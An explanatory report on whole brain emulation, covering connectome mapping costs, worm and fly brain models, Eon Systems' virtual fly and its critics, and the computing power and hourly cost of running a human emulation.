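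Images of a whole human brain at 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel would take up between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the brain's size. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's digital storage held about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Storing 2.4 zettabytes would cost about $26 billion at the 2023 hard-disk price of $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues quote. Collins and colleagues estimate that the images would take up 0.2 zettabytes, because they assume larger voxels and one byte per voxel.

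One compression method has shrunk electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making tracing noticeably worse. At that ratio, 2.4 zettabytes would shrink to less than 20 exabytes, and the disks would cost about $200 million. But compression might discard detail that later turns out to matter for emulation, and by then there would be no tissue left to image again.

Proofreading remains the hardest work to eliminate. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked in the human sample H01. At that rate, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million person-years, and it would still take 1.8 million if the work became 84 times faster. With today's best software, a project could hire enough people to finish a mouse map. For a human map, software would have to correct virtually all of its own mistakes.

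Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm map, in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even if it fell by the same factor again, to about 60 cents, mapping a human brain would cost about $52 billion. To map one for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. The $100 figure is also for small brains, and larger ones currently cost more per neuron. Schons says proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 for each neuron in a rodent.

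He estimates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion if software takes over proofreading but microscopes and storage stay at today's prices. He expects a whole human emulation to cost only tens of billions by the late 2040s, so his schedule seems to depend on imaging becoming cheaper too.

### Why the brain has to be dead

None of these methods can work on a living person, and better engineering is unlikely to change that. Every known way to scan the brain from outside the head reaches a physical limit well before it can resolve a synapse.

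Magnetic resonance imaging picks up a faint signal from the hydrogen in each voxel. Shrinking the voxels from 100 micrometres across to the 10 nanometres needed would leave a trillionth of the hydrogen in each, and the signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise.

X-rays reach much deeper than light and can in theory show details of about 10 nanometres, but the dose destroys the sample. An international project called SYNAPSE plans to X-ray an entire preserved human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, and at that speed a whole brain would take a little over two years. The images will show cells and long-distance fibres, but not synapses.

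Even if a scanner did no harm, the brain would move and change during the scan. It shifts with every heartbeat and breath, which disturbs electrode recordings during surgery, and its synapses can change within minutes. A year-long scan would therefore show different synapses as they were at different times. Finishing in a minute would require collecting data about 500,000 times faster. The devices Freitas proposed, which would work inside the brain, might avoid some of these limits if anyone could build them.

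### Whether mapping rules out emulation first

Researchers can store dead tissue and image it for as long as they like, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues think mapping a mammal's brain is difficult but faces no fundamental barrier. The need to map a brain therefore doesn't by itself rule out emulation before superhuman AI, but it makes that order very unlikely if superhuman AI arrives in the early 2030s.

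If E11 Bio finishes mapping a mouse brain on schedule in 2029 and a human scan starts the next year with 1,100 of the light-sheet microscopes described above, the images would be complete around 2040. Finishing by the end of 2032 would take nearly 4,000 microscopes. A rich company could easily pay for them, but the scan would have to start before anyone had tested the whole process on more than one mammal, and a mistake in the chemistry could ruin the only copy of the brain. Superhuman AI might shorten the work, but in that case it would have arrived before whole brain emulation.

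If superhuman AI takes until 2050 or later, there may be enough time to map a human brain first. Collins and colleagues thought in 2024 that expansion microscopy might make a human map feasible in about 25 to 50 years (2049 to 2074), but called this highly uncertain. They saw little prospect of doing it with electron microscopes. Schons's date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, would require a map slightly before that range begins. His date is possible if the mouse projects succeed soon and someone then spends tens of billions of dollars on a human brain, but no government or company has promised the money.

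## From a wiring diagram to a working brain model

Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has turned it into a faithful emulation. Modelers have had more success with the fruit fly, where very simple models built from its wiring have correctly predicted what many of its neurons do. If wiring is nearly enough, a human emulation could follow soon after a human wiring map. Otherwise, researchers will have to measure much more, much of it in living brains, and emulation will probably arrive later.

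### The worm, forty years after its map

The 1986 map took about 15 years to make and combined parts of several worms. It included about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are electrical synapses. It could not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. To measure that directly, a researcher has to cut into a worm, hold it still and record from one cell or a few at a time.

*OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) described an international project to model the worm's neurons and body together. Zanichelli and colleagues say the project had direct measurements of only a few ion channels, the pores that let current through a neuron's membrane, and had to infer other values from different species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version they reviewed, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not react to touch or smell.

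BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added that feedback. Its simulated neurons move a soft body with 96 muscles, the movement changes what the worm senses, and the new sensations go back to the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real worm does. The model divides each neuron into tiny compartments and includes 14 types of ion channel. Deleting the synapses and gap junctions, or the neurons' branches, made it harder for the worm to move forward.

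This is much more biological detail than any fly model has, but BAAIWorm covers only 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and one kind of behaviour. Real worms also sleep, search for food and learn which smells to avoid. The team checked its neuron models against direct recordings from five cells and gave the other neurons values from cells with similar functions. It also adjusted the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the synapses are right.

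Better recordings would help, but they are hard to make because the worm rarely keeps still. Its soft body bends as it crawls, which moves and squashes the neurons, so software has to match each glowing dot in one image to the same neuron in the next. About half of the neurons are close together in the head, and the rest are spread along the body. One of the largest studies recorded about 150 head neurons in some 60 crawling worms, for around 1,000 minutes in total. It measured them 1.7 times a second, too slow to catch rapid changes.

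The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay by supporters of modelling a whole worm, is more optimistic. It argues that tools for mapping, stimulating and recording neurons already work across the worm's entire nervous system. This has been demonstrated, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no large set of recordings on that scale. The essay itself says a model would need several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals.

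The strongest evidence that the worm's wiring is not enough to model its brain comes from an experiment in which researchers switched on neurons with light and watched how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram suggests, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, and the worm's genes encode more than 300 of them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no model of the worm includes neuropeptides.

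### A fly model with one adjustable number

A fly has over 400 times as many neurons as a worm, so it might seem a harder animal to model. Yet Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, got useful predictions from a model of 127,400 fly neurons with almost no biological detail. Every neuron in it is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same properties as every other. These equations determine the voltage v of neuron i:

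dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

g_i → g_i + w_ji, each time neuron j fires

V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and g is the combined effect of incoming signals. The neuron is leaky because its voltage drifts back to rest when the signals stop, over a time T of 20 milliseconds. The effect of the signals fades faster, over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

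The wiring enters through w_ji, the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i:

w_ji = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × W

The number of synapses comes from FlyWire's map. The sign depends on which chemical the software predicted neuron j releases. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. W is 0.275 millivolts for every synapse, and it is the only number they adjusted to make the model work.

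For example, one spike through an excitatory connection of 20 synapses adds 20 × 0.275 = 5.5 millivolts to g. Because g fades quickly, the neuron's voltage rises by only about 0.9 millivolts, peaking roughly 9 milliseconds later. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. A single spike could cause that only through a connection of about 160 synapses or more, so most neurons in the model fire only when many signals arrive close together.

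### From sugar to the proboscis

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 starts the movement by lifting the largest segment. *Motor control of Drosophila feeding behavior* found no sign of direct connections between sugar-sensing neurons and the motor neurons of the proboscis, so the signal has to pass through other neurons.

Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at different rates. Firing at 10 spikes a second activated 45 neurons, and firing at 200 spikes a second activated 455, including MN9. To find out which neurons mattered, they activated the most responsive ones one at a time, then silenced each in turn while the sugar neurons fired. They found 47 neurons that responded to sugar and could also set off MN9 when activated alone. For 14 of these, silencing just that neuron weakened MN9's response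 by more than a fifth.

The team chose W to make MN9 respond strongly to sugar, so the response alone is not independent evidence for the model. But the response also depended on the wiring. When the team shuffled the weights at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation using the real weights.

The team then tested the model against living flies. In the largest test, they used flies with a light-sensitive protein in one type of neuron at a time, shone a red laser on them and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 of the 106 types tested would make the proboscis lift, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did.

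The model was therefore right about 101 of 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types lifted the proboscis, so always predicting no lift would have been right for 87 percent. A better sign of the model's ability is that it identified 10 of those 14 types and wrongly included only one other.

Other tests were harder to pass by guessing. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly excited the cell, and recordings from flies showed the same, though a person reading the map would expect both groups to excite it. The model also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to salt, would hold back the proboscis when the fly tasted weak sugar but not when it tasted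 strong sugar.

In all, Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91 percent agreed with their experiments. Without the large laser test, the figure was 84 percent. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it would be hard to explain if the wiring carried little information about function.

The model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, probably because its simulated neurons are silent until something excites them. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another neuron, which has no effect if that neuron is already silent. Another cell type, Usnea, helps real flies to feed but had no effect on feeding in the model. When the team disabled, only in Usnea, a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced. Neuropeptides therefore seem to matter in the fly as well as the worm.

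Some results depend on guesses about how the chemicals that carry signals between neurons affect them. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in a fly. When the team assumed it excites them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the laser test rose from 1 to 16 percent.

The tests also covered a very small part of what a fly does. They involved two reflexes with short paths from sense to movement, and mainly checked whether a neuron would respond, not when or how strongly. Even when simulating the taste of strong sugar, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's neurons were active. The rest were silent, unlike those in a living fly.

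### Training the unknown parts

Jakob Macke, a machine-learning researcher, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow from one place to another, but not which route it takes. He and his colleagues tried to find the route by combining the connectome with knowledge of what the circuit does.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons, of 64 types, that help a fly see motion (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*). They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties and that synapses between the same two types have the same strength, which left 734 unknown parameters. Without the wiring diagram, there would have been more than a million.

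The researchers found the 734 numbers the way engineers train an artificial neural network. They showed the model videos, compared its estimate of how things were moving with the right answer, and repeatedly adjusted the numbers a little to reduce the error. They didn't use recordings of fly neurons in training, so they could test the model against recordings from 26 earlier studies.

Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the trained models, taken together, were right about all 32. They also identified the neurons that respond to movement in particular directions. This success depended on both the detailed map and the task. Models with the same wiring but random values for the other numbers did badly on direction, and models trained with only a rough version of the wiring predicted the neurons' activity poorly.

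But even both together did not determine how every type of neuron behaves. The team trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same videos. In some, a type of neuron called T4c responded to upward movement, as it does in flies. In others, it responded to downward movement or to no particular direction. The average error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, so models with the wrong direction performed almost as well. A recording of T4c would rule out the wrong models and also settle how two of the neuron types that feed into it behave.

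This is encouraging for emulation because modellers might need to record only some cell types. It also shows how a trained model can produce the right output through the wrong mechanism, which would make it a simulation and not an emulation. The method also needs a task on which to score the model. Neuroscientists can easily choose one for this part of the fly's brain because they know it detects motion, but they could not do the same for most of the human cortex.

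### Did Eon upload a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Philip Shiu, first author of the 2024 fly model, is now Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

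A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly works. Its brain is the 2024 model described above, which receives input from the visual model. Its body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body.

FlyWire's map stops at the neck, so the brain model has no nerve cord to work the legs. Eon reads the activity of only a handful of the neurons that carry commands down from the brain and passes it to separate controllers, which it had trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The work divides up as follows:

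| Behaviour | What comes from the wired brain model | What the engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A signal for forward speed | The leg movements |
| Turning | Signals from two types of steering neuron | How far each signal turns the body, and the leg movements |
| Grooming | The path from touch neurons in the antennae to the command to groom | Virtual dust, and the leg movements |
| Feeding | The path from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | The link from MN9 to the virtual proboscis |
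| Vision | Activity in the visual neurons | Nothing yet, as vision has little effect on behaviour |

Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but viewers naturally take the lifelike walking as evidence that the brain is lifelike, even though the walking is the part that depends least on the brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of a trained neural network, without a connectome.

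Futurism reported that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. The Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant traced the number to Eon's announcements and pointed out that the 2024 paper gives 91 percent. The 95 percent may come from the laser test, where the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types. Both figures measure how well a model without a body predicted experiments on feeding and grooming, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

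### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues replied with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate the model's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one, although a worm has no legs and has fewer neurons in its whole body than a fly uses to move its legs.

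The experiment shows that a trained link between brain and body can produce realistic walking from almost any brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model that Eon used, likewise said that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might walk. He added that Eon had not published enough for anyone to tell whether its fly was better. Shiu partly agreed. He accepted that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

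Eon's technical post was already more careful than its headlines. It says that Eon chose somewhat arbitrarily how strongly each neuron affects the body, that the model largely lacks learning, hunger and other internal states, and that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

The sphinx doesn't undermine everything in the video, because it has little bearing on the paths from sugar to MN9 and from the antennae to the grooming command, which the 2024 study had tested in living flies. Reviewers for the journal eLife thought the sphinx paper a useful counterpoint to sensational claims, but wanted more rigour and more discussion of earlier worm models. The most helpful test would be to shuffle the connections in Eon's brain model and see whether the virtual fly can still find its food and clean itself, but Eon's post doesn't report one. According to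 Troitsky Variant, Eon had still not published a peer-reviewed paper on the virtual fly by mid-October.

It also reports that Eon raised $3.5 million in its seed round in December 2025. Mapping a mouse brain alone would probably cost over $100 million, so a faithful mouse emulation by 2028 is very unlikely.

### The flies that played video games

More virtual flies appeared in September 2026, after researchers released the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. People posted videos of this connectome playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom, playing Minecraft and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind the videos. He concluded that most of those he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and that nobody had uploaded a fly.

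The Beat Saber demonstration was, according to its creator, overtrained on one song and did not work on others. It made little use of what the fly was supposed to be seeing. In some other projects, people trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which could learn the game regardless of the wiring. In others, they trained through the connectome itself. Mineault thought these projects were good fun and good publicity for neuroscience, but that the connectome was irrelevant to them.

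He was more hopeful about the map. It includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now trace commands from the brain to the leg motor neurons, a step for which Eon had to use trained controllers. They still have to model the muscles, and getting an intact connectome to control a body is still an unsolved problem. But a simulated fly that walked using its own nerve cord would be much better evidence than any video so far.

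### What a wiring map leaves out

A map made with an electron microscope lacks several things that affect how a brain works:

- **Synaptic strength.** Modellers have only the number of synapses to go by, not how much current each one passes or how quickly.
- **Ion channels.** These determine how easily a neuron fires and whether it fires steadily or in bursts.
- **Gap junctions.** The fly maps don't show them, and the worm maps probably miss some.
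- **Neuromodulation.** Sensors that show dopamine, neuropeptides and similar chemicals in a living brain exist for only a small fraction of them.
- **Glia.** Maps show where these cells are but not what they do, and the fly models ignore them.
- **Plasticity.** The map shows the connections at one moment and contains no rule for how they change.

It is unclear how much each of these matters. The fly models did well at feeding and motion detection without most of them, but those are fast, fairly fixed responses, where one would expect wiring to matter most. Eon Systems notes that hunger, recent experience and mating can all change how a real fly responds to the same sensation. A model without neuromodulation would have trouble reproducing these changes.

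Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing information, but they have serious limits. The most complete cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain. In mice, even recordings of a million neurons cover only around 1 percent. The zebrafish recordings usually last minutes or hours and require holding the fish's head still. Most track calcium and sample it only 1 to 30 times a second.

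### Why a fixed model cannot learn

In the 2024 fly model, the weights w_ji never change. After a simulated taste of sugar, g fades within a few milliseconds and the voltages return to rest soon afterwards. If nothing else is happening, the model is then back in exactly its earlier state, so it learns nothing from repeated tastes and responds to each as if it were the first.

A network with fixed weights can hold information for a while if its neurons keep each other firing. The fly's internal compass seems to work this way, and a similar model has reproduced it. But the information disappears when the firing stops. Lasting memories need something in the brain to change and stay changed, most likely the synapses.

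An emulation with frozen synapses might therefore keep the memories the person had when scanned, provided the scan captured the strengths of the synapses. It could perhaps hold a short conversation, but it could not remember the conversation the next day or learn a new job. This would make it of limited use as a worker and a poor continuation of the person's life.

Adding plasticity requires knowing the learning rules. Under the simplest rule, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it fire at nearly the same time. Real synapses can follow different rules, and the effect may depend on which chemicals are present. To find a particular synapse's rule, a researcher would want to measure its strength, record the neurons on both sides while the animal learns, and then measure the strength again.

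Electron microscopy allows only the last of these measurements, because the animal has to be dead. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but it is hard to tell which differences come from the training, because the animals would have differed anyway. Even in worms of the same age and sex, up to 40 or 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between animals. Researchers can watch some synapses change in living animals, but not all the synapses in a brain. Recordings last at most a hundredth of an animal's life, which is far too short to follow most of what it learns.

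### Learning the rules in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines function in animals small enough to measure completely. Researchers would record the neurons of a worm, fish or fly, switch them on and off to see what each one affects, and then map the wiring and important molecules in the same animal. With data from enough animals, they could train a model to predict how a neuron or synapse behaves from its structure. They would then apply the model to maps of larger brains.

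There are good reasons to think this could partly work. Neurons of the same type tend to behave alike, which is why 734 numbers were enough for 45,669 neurons in the visual model. Expansion microscopy can add information about proteins. Researchers may also be able to test much of a fly's brain in small pieces. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes measuring how each neuron affects the others. It found that a simple model of the fly's brain divides into small groups of neurons that have little effect on the rest.

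The difficult step is moving from small animals to large ones. Most worm neurons don't seem to fire spikes, and the worm relies unusually heavily on neuropeptides, so its rules may be of little use for modeling a mouse. Fly neurons do spike, but Mineault notes that the fly brain's function depends mostly on wiring that is similar across flies, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. A method that works well for a fly's reflexes could fail for the parts of a human brain that people most want to copy. The larval zebrafish is a better test because it is a vertebrate, but it has no cortex like ours.

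Several results would make the optimists' plan much more convincing:

- A worm model correctly predicts how switching on one neuron affects the others in worms it was not trained on, including the cases where the wiring alone gives the wrong answer.
- A model built from the map of a single zebrafish predicts recordings of that same fish which the modellers had held back, and does much better than the same model with shuffled connections.
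- Researchers train an animal, map its brain, and find that the model gives the trained response even though they never recorded that animal's neurons.
- Rules learned in fish or flies predict the activity of the mouse neurons in MICrONS, which researchers have both recorded and mapped.

The last of these would matter most for a human emulation. A serious attempt does not have to wait for a whole mouse map, because the mouse data already exist, though few of the axons have been corrected.

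The plan would be in serious doubt if researchers had measured the worm completely, including its neuropeptides, and still could not predict what an unfamiliar worm would do, or if models continued to need new recordings for every new animal or cell type. In the second case, emulating a human would require recording most of a living human brain, which is decades away at the current pace.

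## The computing power an emulation needs

Even with a complete wiring map and the right rules for every neuron, researchers would need a computer powerful enough to run the model. How powerful depends on how much detail the model must include, which is still unsettled. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. The requirement is easier to work out for the simpler kinds of model that people build today.

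### How to calculate it

A computer runs a brain model in small steps of simulated time. The most straightforward program updates every neuron and every synapse at each step, so

operations per second = updates per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse).

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 synapses per neuron. A fly brain has about 140,000 neurons and 130 million synapses. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that reliable synapse counts for whole brains are hard to find. If mouse neurons have as many synapses on average as human neurons, a mouse brain has about 140 billion synapses.

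A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per simulated millisecond. Suppose it takes 40, the computer updates the model 1,000 times a second, and each synapse costs two operations, one to multiply and one to add. For a human, this gives

1,000 × (86 billion × 40 + 170 trillion × 2) ≈ 3.4 × 10^17.

Zanichelli and colleagues also consider a more detailed model, which divides each neuron into five compartments with their own voltages and ion channels. Its synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds with repeated use. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong memo, takes the costs from their data: 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse, with 10,000 updates a second. A human brain then needs

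10,000 × (86 billion × 345 + 170 trillion × 8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19.

Engineers measure this in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 of them, a petaFLOP/s 10^15 and an exaFLOP/s 10^18.

| Brain | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.3 teraFLOP/s | 11 teraFLOP/s |
| Mouse | 0.3 petaFLOP/s | 11 petaFLOP/s |
| Human | 0.3 exaFLOP/s | 14 exaFLOP/s |

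Synapses account for at least 95 percent of the computation in every case. The five-compartment model needs about 40 times as much computation, mainly because it updates the synapses ten times as often and uses four times as many operations per update.

This probably explains why published figures for a mouse range from about 0.1 petaFLOP/s to 5–10 petaFLOP/s. Schons gives the higher figure and says it is for the simplest possible neurons. But his figure for a human, about 10 exaFLOP/s, is close to the total for five-compartment neurons and about 30 times the total for point neurons. The hardware chapter of the 2025 report covers both kinds of model, so he seems to have quoted the figure for the detailed model but described the simple one. The lower mouse figure is about right for point neurons.

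Neither calculation includes long-term learning, neuromodulation or glia. They also leave out the computing power needed to fit the model to recordings, which Zanichelli and colleagues could not estimate reliably.

### Why moving data takes longer than arithmetic

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) sold for AI, can do about 67 trillion operations a second on a brain model, so the five-compartment human model would need about 209,000 H100s for its arithmetic. The H100 also has much faster circuits for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which is most of what AI models need, but a brain model can't use them because its connections are too sparse and irregular.

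Zanichelli and colleagues thought Colossus, a data centre owned by xAI, might be large enough. It then had 100,000 H100s and a theoretical speed of more than 100 exaFLOP/s, but that figure counts circuits a brain model can't use. Without them, Colossus would have reached about 6.7 exaFLOP/s, half of what the model needs.

Reading the data is a much bigger problem. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model takes up 2.7 petabytes, and the program has to read all of it 10,000 times a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the job would take

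(2.7 petabytes × 10,000) ÷ 3 terabytes ≈ 9 million chips.

That is more than 40 times as many as the arithmetic requires. The gap has been widening because, every two years, the arithmetic speed of chips has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold.

Most of the reading is unnecessary, however. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so nothing happens at a given synapse in most steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. According to the LessWrong memo, this reduces the arithmetic for synapses about 800-fold if neurons fire once a second. The total arithmetic falls only about 40-fold, because the neurons still need continuous updating.

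The chips need enough memory to hold every synapse, including the idle ones. They must also send spikes to each other, since a neuron on one chip may connect to neurons on many others. Every chip must finish exchanging spikes before the next step can begin, so one congested link can delay the whole simulation.

Neuromorphic chips, which are event-driven, could help. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Its synapse count is close to the estimate for a mouse brain but less than a thousandth of the estimate for a human brain.

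### The Fudan University simulation

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest practical test, a simulation of 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs at Fudan University in Shanghai. Each simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times. The commonly quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore applies to a very active brain. At that speed, the five simulated minutes that Schons mentions would have taken about ten hours.

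This was a great improvement on a simulation from about a decade before, in which 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer needed 41 minutes to simulate one second of a network with 1.86 billion neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the Fudan system, reports that memory access and communication limited the system's speed more than arithmetic did. Some parts of the brain send out up to 35 times as many connections as others, which can overload some of the links between chips. The Fudan team roughly halved the heaviest traffic by choosing which neurons to put on each chip.

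The simulation's wiring was largely a guess. The team took MRI scans of one of its own members and divided his brain into cubes 3 millimetres across. Each cube in the cortex held more than 800,000 simulated neurons. The scans showed roughly which cubes connect to each other, but not which way signals travel between them. The program then connected individual neurons at random to fit these estimates.

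The model also had too few synapses. Schons puts its average at about 600 per neuron, compared with about 2,000 in a real brain, and the model's true average may be even lower. Lu and colleagues gave neurons in the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, 100 inputs each and nearly all the others 1,000. These add up to 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half of the reported total. The team may have counted each connection twice because it acts on two types of receptor.

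Lu and colleagues adjusted the strength of the model's synapses until its activity resembled functional MRI recordings of the same man at rest. They reached a correlation of 0.93, but this is weak evidence that the model works like his brain, because they had fitted it to those recordings and each measurement averages the activity of a huge number of neurons.

In another test, they tried to predict how pleasant he would find 30 pictures. The team used his brain recordings, not the pictures themselves, to work out an input that would reproduce the activity in his visual cortex, and then let the signals spread through the rest of the model. The predicted ratings correlated with his real ones at 0.575. The recordings may already have contained some of the information about his reactions.

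The run is good evidence that existing hardware can hold and update as many simple neurons as a human brain has. It is not an emulation, even by the minimal definition, because it has no accurate connectome. It also leaves out learning and the time signals take to travel between neurons.

Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, estimated that the Fudan model included about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale supercomputer, which can do 10^18 operations a second. They concluded that the largest supercomputers are roughly powerful enough to model every synapse. But the Fudan model ran far slower than real time, and Wang and Aimone would ideally like simulations to run much faster than real time, because learning and many brain diseases develop over weeks or months. They also thought that adding learning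 and realistic dendrites might eventually make neurons need more computing power than synapses.

Other teams have simulated a smaller brain in more detail. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a biophysically realistic model of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes, according to Dueweke of the Allen Institute.

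### What an hour of emulation would cost

The LessWrong memo's estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is for one human emulation running in real time on H100s or their equivalent. Its central figure is 20,000 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at a rental price of $2 per chip. The memo starts from the five-compartment model and assumes that

- long-term plasticity roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory;
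- event-driven updating reduces the arithmetic 10- to 50-fold;
- storing many of the numbers less precisely reduces the memory by about a third;
- engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, except in the 40,000-chip case.

The number of chips depends on how much memory the synapses need. The most doubtful assumption is that some synapses can be deleted, since no one has shown that a detailed brain model would still behave correctly without them. No one has run a model of this size in real time either.

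Adding chips might not make the emulation much faster. Each step covers 100 microseconds of simulated time, and with 20,000 chips, updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, the computer has 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, it has only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. The memo therefore gives about five times human speed as the likely maximum.

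An hour of emulated work would cost $8,000 at that speed and $40,000 in real time. The memo puts the cost of a senior knowledge worker at about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive.

AI models need much less computing power than emulations. On the memo's assumption that one copy of a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s, 20,000 H100s could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If future models need 100 chips each, the same 20,000 could still run 200 copies.

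The price per task differs even more. A language model writes a 2,000-word memo in about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million. An emulation running in real time that took three hours to write the memo would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. AI models often produce many extra tokens while working out an answer, but even a hundred times as many would cost $3 to $9.

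### How much simpler models could save

Point neurons would reduce the arithmetic about 40-fold but save much less memory. Even if the computer stored only six bytes for each synapse's destination and strength, an emulation of a human brain would take up about a petabyte. Holding that would require nearly 13,000 H100s, which would cost about $26,000 an hour.

Deleting 90 percent of the synapses as well would reduce the cost to about $2,600 an hour. If the emulation also ran at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost around $500. That is close to a highly paid person's hourly wage, but only if neither change spoils the emulation.

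A more efficient program that does what the brain does might save much more computing power. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. About 15 H100s could do that much arithmetic, for $30 an hour. But such a program might be only a simulation, or another kind of AI.

Engineers might also train a smaller neural network to imitate a finished emulation. The LessWrong memo suggests this could work for predicting the next few seconds of behaviour, but expresses much less confidence that it could capture how a person's memories and beliefs change over years. To learn that, the network might need years of examples from the full emulation. At $40,000 an hour, running the full emulation in real time for one year would cost about $350 million.

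### What AI's hardware does for emulation

The chips that AI companies have bought remove much of the hardware obstacle. According to a forecast used in the LessWrong memo, the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. That is enough to run about 2,000 emulations, and 1 percent of them could run 20. If emulation needs far more detail than five compartments per neuron, hardware could become the main obstacle again.

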